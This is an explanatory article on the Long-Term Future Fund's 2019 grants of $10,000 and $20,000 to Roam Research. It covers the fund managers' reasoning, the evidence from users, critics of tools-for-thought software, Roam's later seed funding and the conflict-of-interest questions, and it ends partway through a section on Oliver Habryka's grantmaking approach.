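# Oliver Habryka and the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grants to Roam Research

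## What did the fund give Roam Research in 2019, and who argued for it?

Roam Research makes a note-taking application called Roam. In 2019 the company received two grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that paid for projects meant to improve the long-term future, mainly by reducing the risk of global catastrophes. The fund gave it $10,000 in August and another $20,000 in November, and published a short writeup explaining each grant. Alex Zhu wrote the August writeup and Oliver Habryka wrote the November one. Both were on the small team of fund managers who judged applications and recommended grants.

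Zhu's writeup is about three times as long as Habryka's and contains most of the argument for Roam. Habryka's is two short paragraphs, one of them about ending the funding. Habryka is better known for a set of much longer writeups from spring 2019, but those don't cover Roam. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants, none of them to Roam.

### The fund and the people who ran it

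The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, a donation platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran in 2019. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Donors who shared that aim but had no time to compare projects could give to one of the funds and let its managers choose. The LTFF started in 2017 and closed in 2026. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* explains why it closed.

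The team that funded Roam took over the fund in 2018. CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* named Matt Fallshaw as chair and Helen Toner, Habryka, Matt Wage and Zhu as members, with Nick Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer as advisers. The managers could consider any cause focused on the long-term future, but expected to favour research into existential risks (risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), especially work on making advanced artificial intelligence safe. Note-taking software is not an obvious fit for that description, though the description doesn't rule it out. CEA also hoped that a team would find more projects than one person could, because its members' personal networks would reach further. Roam fits that hope, since its chief executive was a friend of Zhu's.

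Fallshaw stepped down the following summer and Wage became chair. The Centre for Effective Altruism announced the change on 9 July in *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). Wage therefore chaired the fund for both Roam rounds. The managers did this work alongside other jobs, and the fund described them as volunteers when it invited questions from the public in December 2020.

Habryka's main job was running LessWrong, an online forum for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence. Habryka's profile on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, reads "Project lead of LessWrong 2.0". He had worked at CEA before that, and he drafted his April and August writeups together with Ben Pace, a colleague at LessWrong. The team outgrew the website and took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, as Habryka (2021) announced in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone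 Infrastructure, come work with us!*

Zhu had been an undergraduate at MIT and had cofounded an enterprise software company. He worked partly as a scout for the fund. In a 2019 forum thread, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, Habryka credited some of the fund's grants to Zhu's networking among people interested in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Zhu's other three writeups that August support this, since all were for individuals who wanted to work on AI safety. Roam was the only company he wrote up. He left the fund early in 2020, according to the Long-Term Future Fund (2020).

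Conor White-Sullivan, Roam's chief executive, built the app with Joshua Brown. According to the White House's *Conor White Sullivan*, a short official biography from the Obama years, he majored in anthropology at the University of Massachusetts and in 2008 founded Localocracy, an online town forum where residents and elected officials could discuss local issues. He later cofounded HuffPost Labs.

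### How an application became a grant

The fund accepted applications for about a month in each of the April and August rounds. In the spring, each manager and adviser could first score every application from −5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet, abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. The managers then held video calls about every application that at least one person liked, and between calls they contacted references and interviewed some applicants. Scores changed a lot as a result. By the end, almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

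Some managers disliked this because they thought it rewarded projects that everyone found vaguely good but nobody found exciting. So partway through the review they tried a different system. Each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the budget, mostly at their own discretion, though a colleague could veto the choice. Each also proposed how to spend a further 45%, and the team added up those proposals until the money ran out. The managers adopted this system, although it only added one grant and removed another.

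By the August round, the fund's managers were still undecided between scoring applications by vote and using budgets, so it is not clear which system they used to approve Roam's application. Under the budget system, one enthusiastic manager could get an unusual project funded if nobody objected, while under the scoring system Zhu would normally have needed at least one strong ally.

Under the conflict-of-interest rule, a manager with a personal tie to an applicant noted it in the spreadsheet, and the other managers decided whether that manager should withdraw from the vote. Any manager could veto any grant.

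Even then the managers could only recommend. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted its April list on the EA Forum, it opened with a warning that CEA still had to carry out its own checks. Two of that round's recommendations never became grants from the fund:

- Lauren Lee had asked for $20,000 to work on preventing burnout. Her request did not meet the legal requirements for a grant to an individual, and CEA turned down a revised version as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor paid instead.
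- Mikhail Yagudin had asked for $28,000 to give copies of a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, to mathematics olympiad medalists. Another private donor stepped in before CEA had made up its mind.

Roam met no such obstacle. The fund listed both of its grants as paid.

The last step was the writeup. In August the author was usually the manager most excited about the grant, and the fund marked exceptions. It marked none for Roam, so Zhu, who wrote that text, was very probably the grant's main supporter. In November the managers were short of time, and Habryka wrote everything. In the forum version, *Long-Term Future Fund*, he added that some of the texts represented the team's consensus more than usual. In his paragraphs on Roam, he uses "I" when he praises the product's design and "we" when he discusses future funding. His authorship is good evidence that he supported the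 November grant, but weaker evidence that he was the one who pushed for it.

### What Roam was in 2019

Roam was a browser-based outliner, a program in which everything a person writes is a bullet point that can hold further bullets beneath it. Zhu and many others in the EA movement already used another outliner, Workflowy. In its one-line summary for the August round, Roam described itself as "Workflowy, but with much more power to organize your thoughts and collaborate with others."

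The extra power came mostly from links between notes that a user can follow in both directions. Every note in Roam lists the notes that link to it, whereas a web page usually doesn't show which other pages link to it.

The Sweet Setup's *A Thorough Beginner's Guide to Roam Research* gives the example of a user taking notes on a book about Leonardo da Vinci that mentions Michelangelo. When the user types Michelangelo's name inside double square brackets, Roam turns the name into a link and creates a page called Michelangelo, which already shows a reference back to the Leonardo notes.

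Suppose the same user puts brackets around the name again a month later, in notes on the Sistine Chapel. The Michelangelo page now shows both lines, the one about Leonardo's book and the one about the chapel, and the user can edit either without leaving the page. The user didn't have to create a folder for Michelangelo or decide which folder the chapel belonged in. Roam also finds places where the user wrote the name without brackets and lists them separately as "unlinked references", which the user can turn into links. Renaming a page updates every link to it.

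Zhu described Roam as an automated version of the Zettelkasten, a method of taking notes on small cards that refer to one another. Koss (2020), in *Roam Is a Note-Taking Tool, and a Dream of a Better Self*, recounts how the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann made the method famous. Luhmann gave each card a number, tags and references to other cards, and credited the system with helping him write dozens of books. Linking two paper cards in both directions requires writing a reference on each, but Roam adds the second reference automatically.

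The product was still rough. Lucas (2019) reported on 27 October, in *Roam Research*, a thread on a forum for outliner enthusiasts, that Roam had launched within the past couple of weeks. Other people in the thread liked the fast search and the graph, which showed all of a user's pages and the links between them. They complained that Roam did not work offline, and one found it too slow to use on a tablet. Several could not tell from the website what Roam was for. White-Sullivan was offering free half-hour calls to anyone who wanted help with it.

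If Lucas had the timing right, the August grant came before Roam's public launch and the November grant about a month after it. But Roam must have had some users before the launch, because Zhu wrote in August that its user base was growing, and he had switched to Roam from Workflowy himself.

### The money

These are the three rounds of 2019, with the totals from the fund's own website.

| Round | Grants | Total | To Roam | Roam's share | Author of the Roam writeup |
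|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 21 | $875,150 | none | – | – |
| August | 13 | $415,697 | $10,000 | 2.4% | Alex Zhu |
| November | 15 | $466,000 | $20,000 | 4.3% | Oliver Habryka |

The rounds' names only roughly match their dates. The fund gives 21 March as the payout date for the April round, and Habryka posted that round to the EA Forum on 23 April. The payout dates for the two rounds that included Roam are 31 August and 22 November, and the November writeups weren't posted to the forum until January 2020. The April round was so much larger partly because the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 during it.

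Roam's grants were small even by the fund's standards. It received $10,000 in August, tied for the smallest grant of that round, and $20,000 in November. The median grant in both rounds was $30,000. Together, Roam's grants made up 1.7% of what the fund gave out across the three rounds.

The published totals for the two rounds differ slightly between versions. On the EA Forum, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave the August total as $439,197, which is $30,000 more than the sum of the grants listed in that post. The forum total for November is $471,000. The same figure appears at the end of the grant list on the fund's website, but the total in the header there is $466,000, which matches the sum of the grants on the page. Roam's two grants are the same amounts in every version. They make up 2.3% of the forum's August total and 4.2% of its November total.

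Zhu wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) that the $10,000 would support Roam's general operating costs, including expenses for White-Sullivan, one employee and several contractors. He did not tie it to a particular feature or say what period it would cover. In the same round, he expected a $30,000 grant to the researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel to support one person for roughly a year and a half. Roam's grant was a third of that sum, divided among a founder, an employee and several contractors, so it would not have lasted long and probably did not cover most of Roam's running costs. In the November writeup, Habryka (2019) did not break down how Roam would spend the $20,000.

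## Why would a fund for the long-term future pay for note-taking software?

Zhu and Habryka both argued that Roam was useful to researchers. Neither explained, when writing about Roam, how better notes would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Readers had to work that part out for themselves, and the full argument probably runs like this:

1. Reducing catastrophic risk depends on research, such as research on making advanced AI safe. Neither manager states this in his Roam writeup, but many of the fund's other grants assume it.
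2. That research depends on how well a fairly small number of people think. Zhu comes close to stating this when he writes that many people in EA treat Workflowy as an integral part of their intellectual process.
3. A better tool for thought, meaning software or a method that helps people think as well as store what they wrote, would make many of those people more productive. Both managers make this claim about Roam.
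4. It would do so cheaply, because serving a hundred researchers costs a software company little more than serving ten. The reader has to supply this.
5. The fund's money would noticeably improve Roam's chances. Neither writeup argues for this either.

White-Sullivan, posting on LessWrong as Roaman, recalled in *Great feedback* that he had spent a long time at a workshop the year before telling people why those who worry about existential risk should care about better tools for thought.

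### Zhu's case in August

In the Long-Term Future Fund's August report, Zhu wrote that he had talked with White-Sullivan occasionally over a year, and had doubted during that time that Roam would ever have active users, let alone achieve its mission. He changed his mind after a call about the grant application. By then Roam had made enough progress, and the possible upside seemed large enough, that he decided to recommend a grant.

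Zhu estimated the upside by comparing Roam with Workflowy. He thought that if Roam succeeded, an experienced Workflowy user would gain at least as much from switching to Roam as they had gained from Workflowy. He called this his "inside view", meaning that he had reasoned it out himself rather than deferring to other people or to the track record of similar products. The claim is a strong one because Zhu himself relied heavily on Workflowy. But it only applies if Roam succeeds, and he gave no probability for that.

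His most striking evidence came from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, who claimed that "the method", meaning the Zettelkasten rather than Roam, had doubled his research productivity. Zhu doesn't name the researcher, but it was very probably Abram Demski. About three weeks after the August payout date, Demski wrote in *The Zettelkasten method* (2019) that White-Sullivan had introduced him to the Zettelkasten early that year, and that he had been telling people it made him "at least 2x" as productive.

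Demski was using paper index cards on a ring. He knew about Roam and liked some of its features, but he strongly recommended trying the method on paper first, because the cards had some advantage that he didn't fully understand. He thought the gain might be closer to threefold for producing ideas and developing them in their early stages. But he found the gain hard to quantify and worried that the method might bias the kinds of ideas he had. Other factors had also cut his research productivity so much that an outsider would not have seen any overall improvement.

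So Zhu's best number is probably one person's estimate of what paper cards did for him. It supports Roam only if Roam can give the same benefit on a screen. White-Sullivan, writing as Roaman, said that most of what makes a Zettelkasten work is thinking explicitly about how ideas relate, whatever tool a person uses. He claimed that Roam made the process much faster than paper, especially once the collection grew large.

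Zhu also cited two pieces by the blogger Sarah Constantin. In the earlier one, a review, she suggested that Roam might become as "profound a mental prosthetic as hypertext". In the later one, Constantin (2019) described writing down reactions to her reading, worries and drafts of arguments under each day's date, indenting supporting points beneath the claims they supported, and linking each concept to its own page. She found that she thought in a more nuanced way when she didn't have to compress an idea until strangers could follow it. She also noticed when she kept coming back to the same thought. Roam differed from everything else she had tried in how little effort it took to make and link a new page. Even so, she wasn't sure she was ready to move all her writing into it.

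Constantin published that endorsement on 28 August, three days before the payout date, so Zhu had probably already recommended the grant by then. He switched from Workflowy himself after making the recommendation, and some of the growth in users he mentions also came later. All three made him feel better about the grant by the time he wrote it up. When he made the decision, his evidence was a promising product, a call with its founder and some enthusiastic early users.

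Those users also had ties to the company. Constantin disclosed that she knew the founders, though they weren't paying her. Demski had learned the method from White-Sullivan, and Zhu was White-Sullivan's friend. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had found Roam independently.

### Habryka's case in November

In November, Habryka wrote that a large number of researchers and other staff at organisations in priority areas had started using Roam since the August grant and seemed to have benefited a lot. He added that the fund had received many positive testimonials and that he found the product well designed himself. These were his only arguments in Roam's favour, and he didn't say how many people used it, name the organisations or quote any of the testimonials.

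Habryka's argument is still better than Zhu's in one way. Zhu had worried that nobody would use Roam, and he based his argument mostly on what it could become. Habryka reported that the people the fund most wanted to help had started using it within about three months.

Habryka had written at more length about why such tools matter in the Long-Term Future Fund's April report, where he explained a grant to Ozzie Gooen, who was building a forecasting platform. Habryka thought that people trying to improve the long-term future were still confused about which problems needed solving and what would count as progress. He thought that to make progress, many people needed a way to work on problems together and record what they had found. He suspected there was a lot of "low-hanging fruit" in designing better online platforms for this, and gave that as his reason for working on LessWrong and two related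 forums.

Habryka's biggest concern was that people might not use what Gooen built. Fallshaw's team had struggled to attract users to its site, PredictionBook. Gooen's previous product, Guesstimate, was a spreadsheet in which every cell holds a probability distribution. Habryka admired it, but it had faltered for lack of users and industry interest. He expected many such projects to fail and didn't think funders should draw strong conclusions from any one failure.

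He had a related worry about Metaculus, a forecasting site with about 10,000 registered users. Nobody was working on it full-time, and he thought projects like this went much better with one fully committed champion. He recommended $70,000 of the $150,000 Metaculus had asked for, partly so that it could hire such a person.

Habryka wrote all of this about forecasting platforms, and he doesn't connect it to Roam in his Roam writeup. Applying it to Roam is an inference, but a reasonable one, because Roam had a committed founder who offered personal calls to new users, and by November it seemed to have solved the problem of getting people to use it. White-Sullivan also remembered hearing "Oli", presumably Habryka, describe an idea for condensing comment threads into summaries that linked back to the original comments, which is close to what Roam does with notes.

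Roam was a weaker fit for Habryka's goal of tools that let many people build on each other's work. Roam promised collaboration in its application, but Constantin valued the software as a private place to think. If most researchers used it her way, it would have made individuals more productive without doing much for the shared record that Habryka had described in April.

### How much would Roam have to help?

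Neither manager published an estimate of Roam's value, so this calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a year of a researcher's work costs $100,000. The two grants came to $30,000, so they break even if they produce an extra 0.3 researcher-years. That would happen if 30 researchers each became 1% more productive for one year (30 × 0.01 = 0.3).

That calculation credits the grants with everything Roam did. If the grants raised Roam's chance of success by only ten percentage points, the gain from success has to be ten times as large, or 3 researcher-years. Thirty people would then need a 10% gain for a year, or 300 people a 1% gain.

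The assumed cost of research also matters. Zhu's estimate for Gietelink Oldenziel's grant works out at $20,000 a year. If the fund could buy more research of similar value at that price, Roam had to be five times as useful to justify its grant.

| Cost of a researcher-year | Effect of the grants on Roam's chance of success | Researcher-years needed if Roam succeeds | Gain needed from 30 people for one year |
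|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | full credit | 0.3 | 1% |
| $100,000 | +10 percentage points | 3 | 10% |
| $20,000 | full credit | 1.5 | 5% |
| $20,000 | +10 percentage points | 15 | 50% |

A 50% gain sounds implausible for a note-taking app, but the same benefit could come from 300 people gaining 5% each, or from thirty people each gaining 5% for ten years. If Roam could reproduce Demski's doubling, each person who experienced it would add the equivalent of a full researcher-year every year. The grants look good if Roam reaches many researchers or dramatically improves a few people's work, but otherwise only on the most generous assumptions.

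The time people spend on the tool also has to be subtracted from the gain. In a working year of 2,000 hours, 1% is 20 hours, or about five minutes per working day. Someone could easily spend that long learning Roam's shortcuts and tidying old pages.

### What the testimonials can show

The people who praised Roam to the fund had chosen to adopt it. Those who tried it briefly and went back to Google Docs had little reason to tell the fund. There were probably many such people, because White-Sullivan acknowledged on LessWrong that most new users never discovered the features that support a Zettelkasten, and that only a small percentage accepted his offer of a call.

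Habryka also gives no assurance that the testimonials for Roam reached the fund through an independent channel. When he recommended a grant to a therapist in the same November round, he noted that the testimonials had come through such a channel, so the therapist couldn't have picked out the positive ones.

The people Habryka described had also used Roam for three months at most, since they had started in August or later. A note-taking system is supposed to become more valuable over years, as old notes become useful again, and nobody could have observed that by November. Their early enthusiasm might also have come from the pleasure of starting over with an empty database.

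Better evidence was scarce. *Crossing the ‘DOI Finish Line’*, an article in the *British Journal of General Practice*, recommends combining Roam with a reference manager, but acknowledges that such tools are too new to have a body of evidence behind them. It cites a study in which academics said that managing their personal knowledge helped their productivity, but those academics didn't have access to tools like Roam.

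Andy Matuschak, a designer who works on tools for thought, has a more general reason to distrust praise for note-taking systems. He points out in *People who write extensively about note-writing rarely have a serious context* that much of the advice comes from people without demanding work of their own to use it on. Luhmann, by contrast, published a great deal of research and wrote very little about his cards. The objection applies less to the fund's evidence than to most praise for Roam, because Habryka was hearing from people with research to do. Their testimonials are decent evidence that Roam suited some working researchers, but can't show how large the benefit was or how long it lasted.

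### Why some users left and others stayed

Dan Shipper used Roam every day and then mostly stopped. In Every's *The Fall of Roam* (2022), he described his collection as a "garbage dump" of links and text. He blamed slow development and the lack of a good mobile app, but his main reason was psychological. Whenever he took a note, he worried about where to put it. Roam's two-way links relieved the worry for a while, because he believed a linked note would be easy to find again. Then he realised he rarely went back to his notes, and the worry returned. He moved his diary to paper and his meeting notes to Apple Notes.

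In *‘Tools For Thought’ Failure*, the essayist Gwern argues that this was bound to happen. A personal database needs constant upkeep, because someone has to enter references, fix dead links and revise outdated material. The software does none of the thinking, so users end up working as their own secretaries and librarians. Gwern grants that the effort can be worthwhile for people who write books or publish a dozen papers a year, because they will eventually use a good share of what they stored. But he thinks most people would be better off without the notes.

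That exception covers some of the people the fund cared about. A researcher who writes constantly is much closer to Luhmann than a typical Roam subscriber is, so Gwern's argument is a stronger objection to Roam as a mass-market product than as a tool for a few hundred researchers. But it also makes the large gains in the break-even example harder to believe, since upkeep reduces even a researcher's gains.

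Gwern also saw little new in Roam, which in 2019 looked like the personal wikis that had existed for years. If so, researchers could have had most of the benefit without the grants. But Demski had used Workflowy and another outliner, Dynalist, and neither could create a new page by linking to it, as wikis do. He considered that feature critical and "all-too-rare" in note-taking software, and Roam had it. An old idea can still be worth funding if nobody has built it into a tool that people will use.

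Demski agreed with Shipper about old notes. In a June 2020 follow-up, he reported that his notes were useful for weeks or months and then went "stale", after which he did better to start afresh. He had seen the same thing with digital notes. But he still found the Zettelkasten's numbering system almost indispensable, because writing notes that way helped him develop ideas as he wrote. People who take notes to work out a thought get most of the benefit while writing, so they lose little if they never reread them, unlike people who mainly want an archive.

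The most persuasive reply to the critics comes from people who kept using Roam for years and produced something with it. *I Wish I Knew How To Quit Roam Research*, from Investing 101, a newsletter about technology companies, is by a writer who discovered Roam at the start of the Covid lockdowns and still used it hourly five years later. He had tried Notion, Obsidian and other alternatives, and had even tried to build his own, but he was writing the newsletter in Roam for the 190th week in a row. He values being able to pull any earlier idea into what he is writing. Yet he no longer recommends Roam, because he thinks most people want a productivity app and Roam isn't one. Another hourly user replied that Roam's heyday was well in the past, but that he kept hearing of people who tried the alternatives and came back.

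This reply comes from a small group of committed users, and it leaves much of Gwern's argument unrefuted, because Gwern would expect a weekly essayist to benefit. But a small group might have been enough for the fund if it included researchers working on catastrophic risks.

### Roam and AI assistants in 2025 and 2026

Roam is still under active development. Roam Research's *2025 Roam Wrapped* (2025) divides the company's newsletters from the year into three themes, one of them AI as a "thinking partner". The company has since added callouts (coloured blocks for warnings and questions) and made various small fixes. An independent developer has built an iPhone app that saves notes offline and sends them to Roam later, which partly addresses a complaint users had in 2019.

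Users have also written extensions that add AI assistants to Roam. Roam Research's *Roam Depot Gems* (2026) describes one, Roam Copilot, which sends the open page and anything visible in the sidebar to an AI model of the user's choice. The user can then ask questions about the notes or request a summary or an outline. Another extension, Chief of Staff, can manage tasks and connect to the user's email and calendar.

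Gwern expected AI to take over much of the upkeep by finding connections between notes and proposing corrections for the user to approve in batches. But he thought getting the full benefit would require a new system designed around the models, rather than AI added to an existing product.

The technology journalist Casey Newton, who had earlier found Roam disappointing, built something closer to that in 2026. He had been keeping short running notes on the stories he followed, but as they multiplied he struggled to keep them current and became reluctant to start new ones. He asked Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, to write a prompt to set up a wiki that AI would write and update for him. One of its pages tracks a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face.

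For someone like Newton, AI can now do much of the filing and updating that once made a large collection of notes laborious to keep. But that is only part of what Roam's early supporters wanted from it. Demski and Constantin valued working out an idea by writing it down, and an assistant that writes the notes for them would skip that step. Constantin still posted a public page of links in Roam in January 2026, *links 1/27/26* (2026), though she has also built an app with Claude that gives her a daily digest of news and science.

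## Why give charitable money to a for-profit startup, and why stop?

Roam Research was a business, and neither Zhu nor Habryka explained why a charitable fund should pay for one. Zhu said only that his grant would cover general operating costs. Habryka came closest in November, when he wrote that the fund didn't plan to recommend Roam for another grant, mostly because it was well suited to seeking funding more broadly. He said Roam should look for outside money after that round.

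Habryka gave a fuller answer in January 2020, in the comments under the forum version of his writeups. Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting developer the fund had supported in April 2019, had noticed that it made few large, repeated grants to organisations. He saw Roam as the main exception, and Roam was about to lose its funding. Gooen asked who was supposed to fund small and medium-sized groups working on the long-term future.

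Habryka replied that the managers had dropped Roam mainly because they thought it very likely to get venture capital (VC), money from investors who take a share of a young company. White-Sullivan had emailed him a few days earlier to say that Roam had raised its seed round, an early round of such investment. Habryka said this was partly because the grant had given the company "enough runway and funding security" (runway is how long a company can operate before its cash runs out).

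### The case for paying early and leaving early

These remarks suggest an argument for the grants that neither manager spelled out. Suppose Roam makes a safety researcher's work worth $1,000 a year more to society, and the researcher pays $150 for it. A charity would count the full benefit and not only the revenue, so it could sensibly fund the company while investors still think it a poor bet. A small grant keeps Roam going until it has enough users for investors to judge it. After that, charitable money would mostly replace money that investors were willing to provide.

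Roam moved from the fund's support to venture capital, and Habryka described a similar handover for larger charitable projects. He thought the fund should pay for them at first, until they had enough traction for bigger funders to evaluate them more easily. These funders included the large foundation Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the donor Ben Delo. He thought small and early-stage projects were especially short of money because such funders concentrated on larger organisations.

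This also explains why he expected to support purely charitable projects for longer. AI Safety Camp, which trains prospective AI safety researchers, received its third grant from the fund in the same November round. It couldn't sell shares, so without the fund it would have needed another donor.

Roam's access to investors counted against longer support, though its size wouldn't have ruled it out. Habryka thought organisations with two to six employees were often too small to be worth a big foundation's attention, and he was open to funding them for years. In August, Roam had a chief executive, one employee and several contractors, which put it at about the bottom of that range.

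Gooen doubted that the handover worked well for charities. About half of the seven or so EA organisations he knew well seemed frustrated with their funding. Large donors gave sporadically, and Open Philanthropy generally covered no more than half of an organisation's budget. After they talked privately, Habryka reported that he and Gooen now agreed more about the value of medium-sized organisations, but that few of them had applied to the fund. Gooen's criticism is serious for charities that leave the fund without another funder ready to take over. Roam found venture capital, and Gooen accepted that this made the fund's support much less important.

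Another possible reason to fund a company is that paying customers test whether its product is any good. Habryka had made this point about a different organisation while discussing the August grants, in the thread *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*. He called charging significant money "at least a basic sanity check on whether you are doing anything real". He had encouraged Lynette Bye, a productivity coach the fund supported, to charge clients something like $50 a session, whether or not that covered her costs.

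Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for EA and AI safety software projects, argued in a 2026 conversation with Habryka that many for-profits get more feedback from reality than research or community-building nonprofits do, because they have to earn revenue. Revenue is good evidence that people want a company's product, but weaker evidence that the product helps with catastrophic risk, since most of the paying customers may not be working on that problem.

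### The two seed rounds

The best-known investment in Roam came eight months after Habryka's comment. On 11 September 2020, the technology news site The Information reported that Roam had raised $9 million at a valuation of $200 million, about 25 times the median for a seed round (Clark, 2020, *A $200 Million Seed Valuation for Roam Shows Investor Frenzy*). More than a dozen backers took part, including Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the venture firms True Ventures and Lux Capital. Roam planned to spend the money on hiring and finishing its mobile app. The pandemic had made investors keen on software for remote work, and Roam's rivals Notion and Coda had also recently raised money at high valuations.

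This was probably not the round Habryka had mentioned, although both were called seed rounds, because he described one that had already closed by January. In *Roam Research for thinking and knowledge management*, a 2020 thread on a forum for Mac users, one person found two different listings for a Roam seed round, and another remembered that the venture firm Chapter One had invested. The thread seems to predate the September news.

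In Sacra's *Jake Chapman, VC behind Roam and Lambda School, on investing*, Chapman also says he missed Roam at the "pre-seed" stage, tried again more than a year later when it was "too late", and finally invested when the last round came together.

*Roam Research, Inc*, from the investment database Preqin, gives $9 million as the total the company had raised, all in September 2020. Either the database missed the earlier round or the $9 million includes it. The size of the earlier round isn't public.

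| Date | Money for Roam | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2019 | $10,000 | Long-Term Future Fund |
| 22 November 2019 | $20,000 | Long-Term Future Fund |
| By January 2020 | seed round, amount unknown | investors, probably including Chapter One |
| Reported 11 September 2020 | $9 million at a $200 million valuation | the Collisons, True Ventures, Lux Capital and others |

### Would investors have come anyway?

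Habryka concluded from the news in January that the fund had been right to rule out further grants. The seed round supports that decision, because a third grant would have added little, but it also raises doubts about the second grant. If the managers already thought in November that Roam was very likely to attract investors, the $20,000 they had just recommended may have made little difference.

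If Roam had a 90% chance of finding investors without help, the two grants could have raised that chance by at most ten percentage points. Their effect on Roam's chance of success would have been even smaller, because a funded startup can easily fail. That is worse than the less generous assumption in the break-even table above.

Other evidence suggests that investors were harder to win over than Habryka implied. According to a press profile quoted in the forum thread *Investor-focused profile of note-taking service Roam Research*, the startup accelerator Y Combinator rejected White-Sullivan five times. He was living in a van to keep Roam's costs down. Seed investors were also unenthusiastic. Chapman turned down an early version that White-Sullivan had built in a weekend. The episode notes for *Jeff Morris Jr*, podcaster Norman Chella's interview with the founder of Chapter One, mention that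 people who had invested in Evernote, an older note-taking app, didn't think Roam was a good investment.

None of these rejections has a precise date, so some may have come well before the fund got involved. But they make it plausible that Roam went through a lean period in which $10,000 mattered. Of the two grants, the August one is more likely to have come during such a period, because it preceded the public launch, when Roam had less to show investors.

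The November grant came at most ten weeks before Habryka's comment about the seed round. Startups often spend months raising money, so White-Sullivan was probably already talking to investors when he received the grant. It may still have helped him, since a founder who can pay next month's bills can more easily turn down a bad offer. Habryka's phrase "funding security" fits this explanation better than the idea that the grant saved the company.

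The grants could also have paid off by speeding up Roam's development. If 300 researchers each eventually became 1% more productive, Roam would add 3 researcher-years every year. At $100,000 per researcher-year, the $30,000 would break even by bringing that benefit forward about five weeks. Paying an employee or contractor a little sooner might plausibly have done this, though nobody has published what the money bought.

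White-Sullivan's view of the grants is known only from Habryka's summary of his email. This is weak evidence, because founders have reason to be generous when they thank a funder. In Ness Labs' *Interview with Conor White-Sullivan of Roam Research*, from early in the pandemic, he said that Roam had "bootstrapped the company" by working with people in AI research, particularly AI safety. He listed people at MIRI and CEA among the earliest users Roam was building for. He didn't mention the grants, and "bootstrapped" usually means growing without outside money. His account suggests that these people were important to Roam as early users, but it doesn't establish whether the fund's money was important.

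### What venture capital might do to the tool

Gooen was glad that Roam had raised its seed round, but he was generally uneasy about VC funding for tools used by the EA movement. He worried that reaching the scale investors need could require sacrifices that make a tool much less useful for EA work, a pressure he had felt himself while working on Guesstimate. He thought Roam might be one of the lucky exceptions, but advised others against copying it.

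The arithmetic supports him. One user in the Mac forum thread was tempted by a $500 Roam plan. If 300 researchers bought it, Roam would take in $150,000, a tiny fraction of its $200 million valuation. Investors who paid that price needed Roam to appeal to far more people than the fund had in mind. Chapman says he imagines a world where everyone uses Roam. The notes to Chella's episode include a remark that Roam was initially meant for power users, followed by one that it should aim to reach as many people as possible.

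In *Read A $200 Million Seed Valuation for Roam Shows Investor Frenzy*, a blogger responding to the September news thought Roam should have avoided VC. He reasoned that if an 11-person company could support itself from its users, it would do better to keep the value for itself. The Hustle, a business newsletter, reported that Roam was already profitable, so it may have been able to do without VC.

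Roam had a mobile app to finish and people to hire, so the blogger went too far in also claiming that the only reason to take VC money was to do something questionable with users' data later. A privacy lawyer in the Mac forum thread had looked at Roam's policy and thought it "pretty good" by modern standards.

Gooen's fear doesn't seem to have come true as he described. Roam remained a demanding tool that some heavy users kept for years, and the common complaint was that it improved too slowly. But his warning points to a weakness in the plan to hand Roam over to investors. A foundation that takes over funding a charity from the fund usually wants roughly what the fund wanted, but a venture capitalist needs a return, and the fund had no say in what Roam did to provide one.

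### Who gets the profit?

A grant normally gives the donor no share in a company's later success. Suppose the fund had used its $30,000 to buy shares at the median seed valuation. The Information's comparison implies that valuation was about $8 million, so the fund would have owned just under 0.4% of Roam. At the September 2020 price, ignoring dilution by later investors, that stake would have been worth about $750,000, more than the fund gave out in the whole November round.

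That figure is only a value on paper. The fund would have needed a buyer for its shares before it could spend any of it, and Roam later lost many of its users. Negotiating shares for such small sums would also have taken up the volunteer managers' time and incurred legal fees. And a stake would have given the fund its own financial reason to want Roam to pursue a mass market.

The fund probably got nothing in return for the grants, but this isn't certain. The press profile lists the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) among Roam's early investors, along with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. CEA ran the fund's platform in 2019, so the journalist was most likely counting the grants as an investment. Neither writeup mentions shares, a loan or repayment, and no terms are public. Tallinn is also the main donor to SFF, one of the larger funders Habryka had in mind. He did back Roam,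 apparently as an investor, but it's unclear from the profile whether he did so before or after the grants.

The prospect of private profit also makes Zhu's friendship with White-Sullivan more awkward. Money that helps a startup survive can make its founder's shares more valuable, which isn't a concern when a friend runs a charity. In the Long-Term Future Fund's August report, Zhu disclosed that they were friends and had been housemates for a few months. Habryka added his own assessment, as a more neutral voice, for another August grant to a man who was living with Zhu at the time, but nobody did the same for Roam.

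## How did the grants fit Habryka's approach to grantmaking?

The Roam grants fit most of what Habryka wrote in 2019 about how he chose projects. Roam worked in an area he considered important, received little money, and had satisfied users among the people he wanted to help. The grants fit least well with his aim of publishing the reasons that drove each decision, since he covered Roam in two short paragraphs.

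### Choosing from the people who applied

In the Long-Term Future Fund's August report, Habryka explained that he was mostly limited to choosing from existing applications. He had ideas for projects he would rather have funded, and for how almost every grantee could do better, but little time to act on them. So he often recommended a project because it was one of the few available of a kind he thought important and it passed "a moderate bar for quality".

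Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, for example, received $20,000 that August to write fiction about catastrophic risks, partly because nobody else had proposed anything similar. In an earlier round, Habryka had backed Orpheus Lummis's plan for an informal AI safety conference in Montreal. He thought the event would be valuable even if Lummis ran it only moderately well, though he could imagine applicants he would have been more excited to fund.

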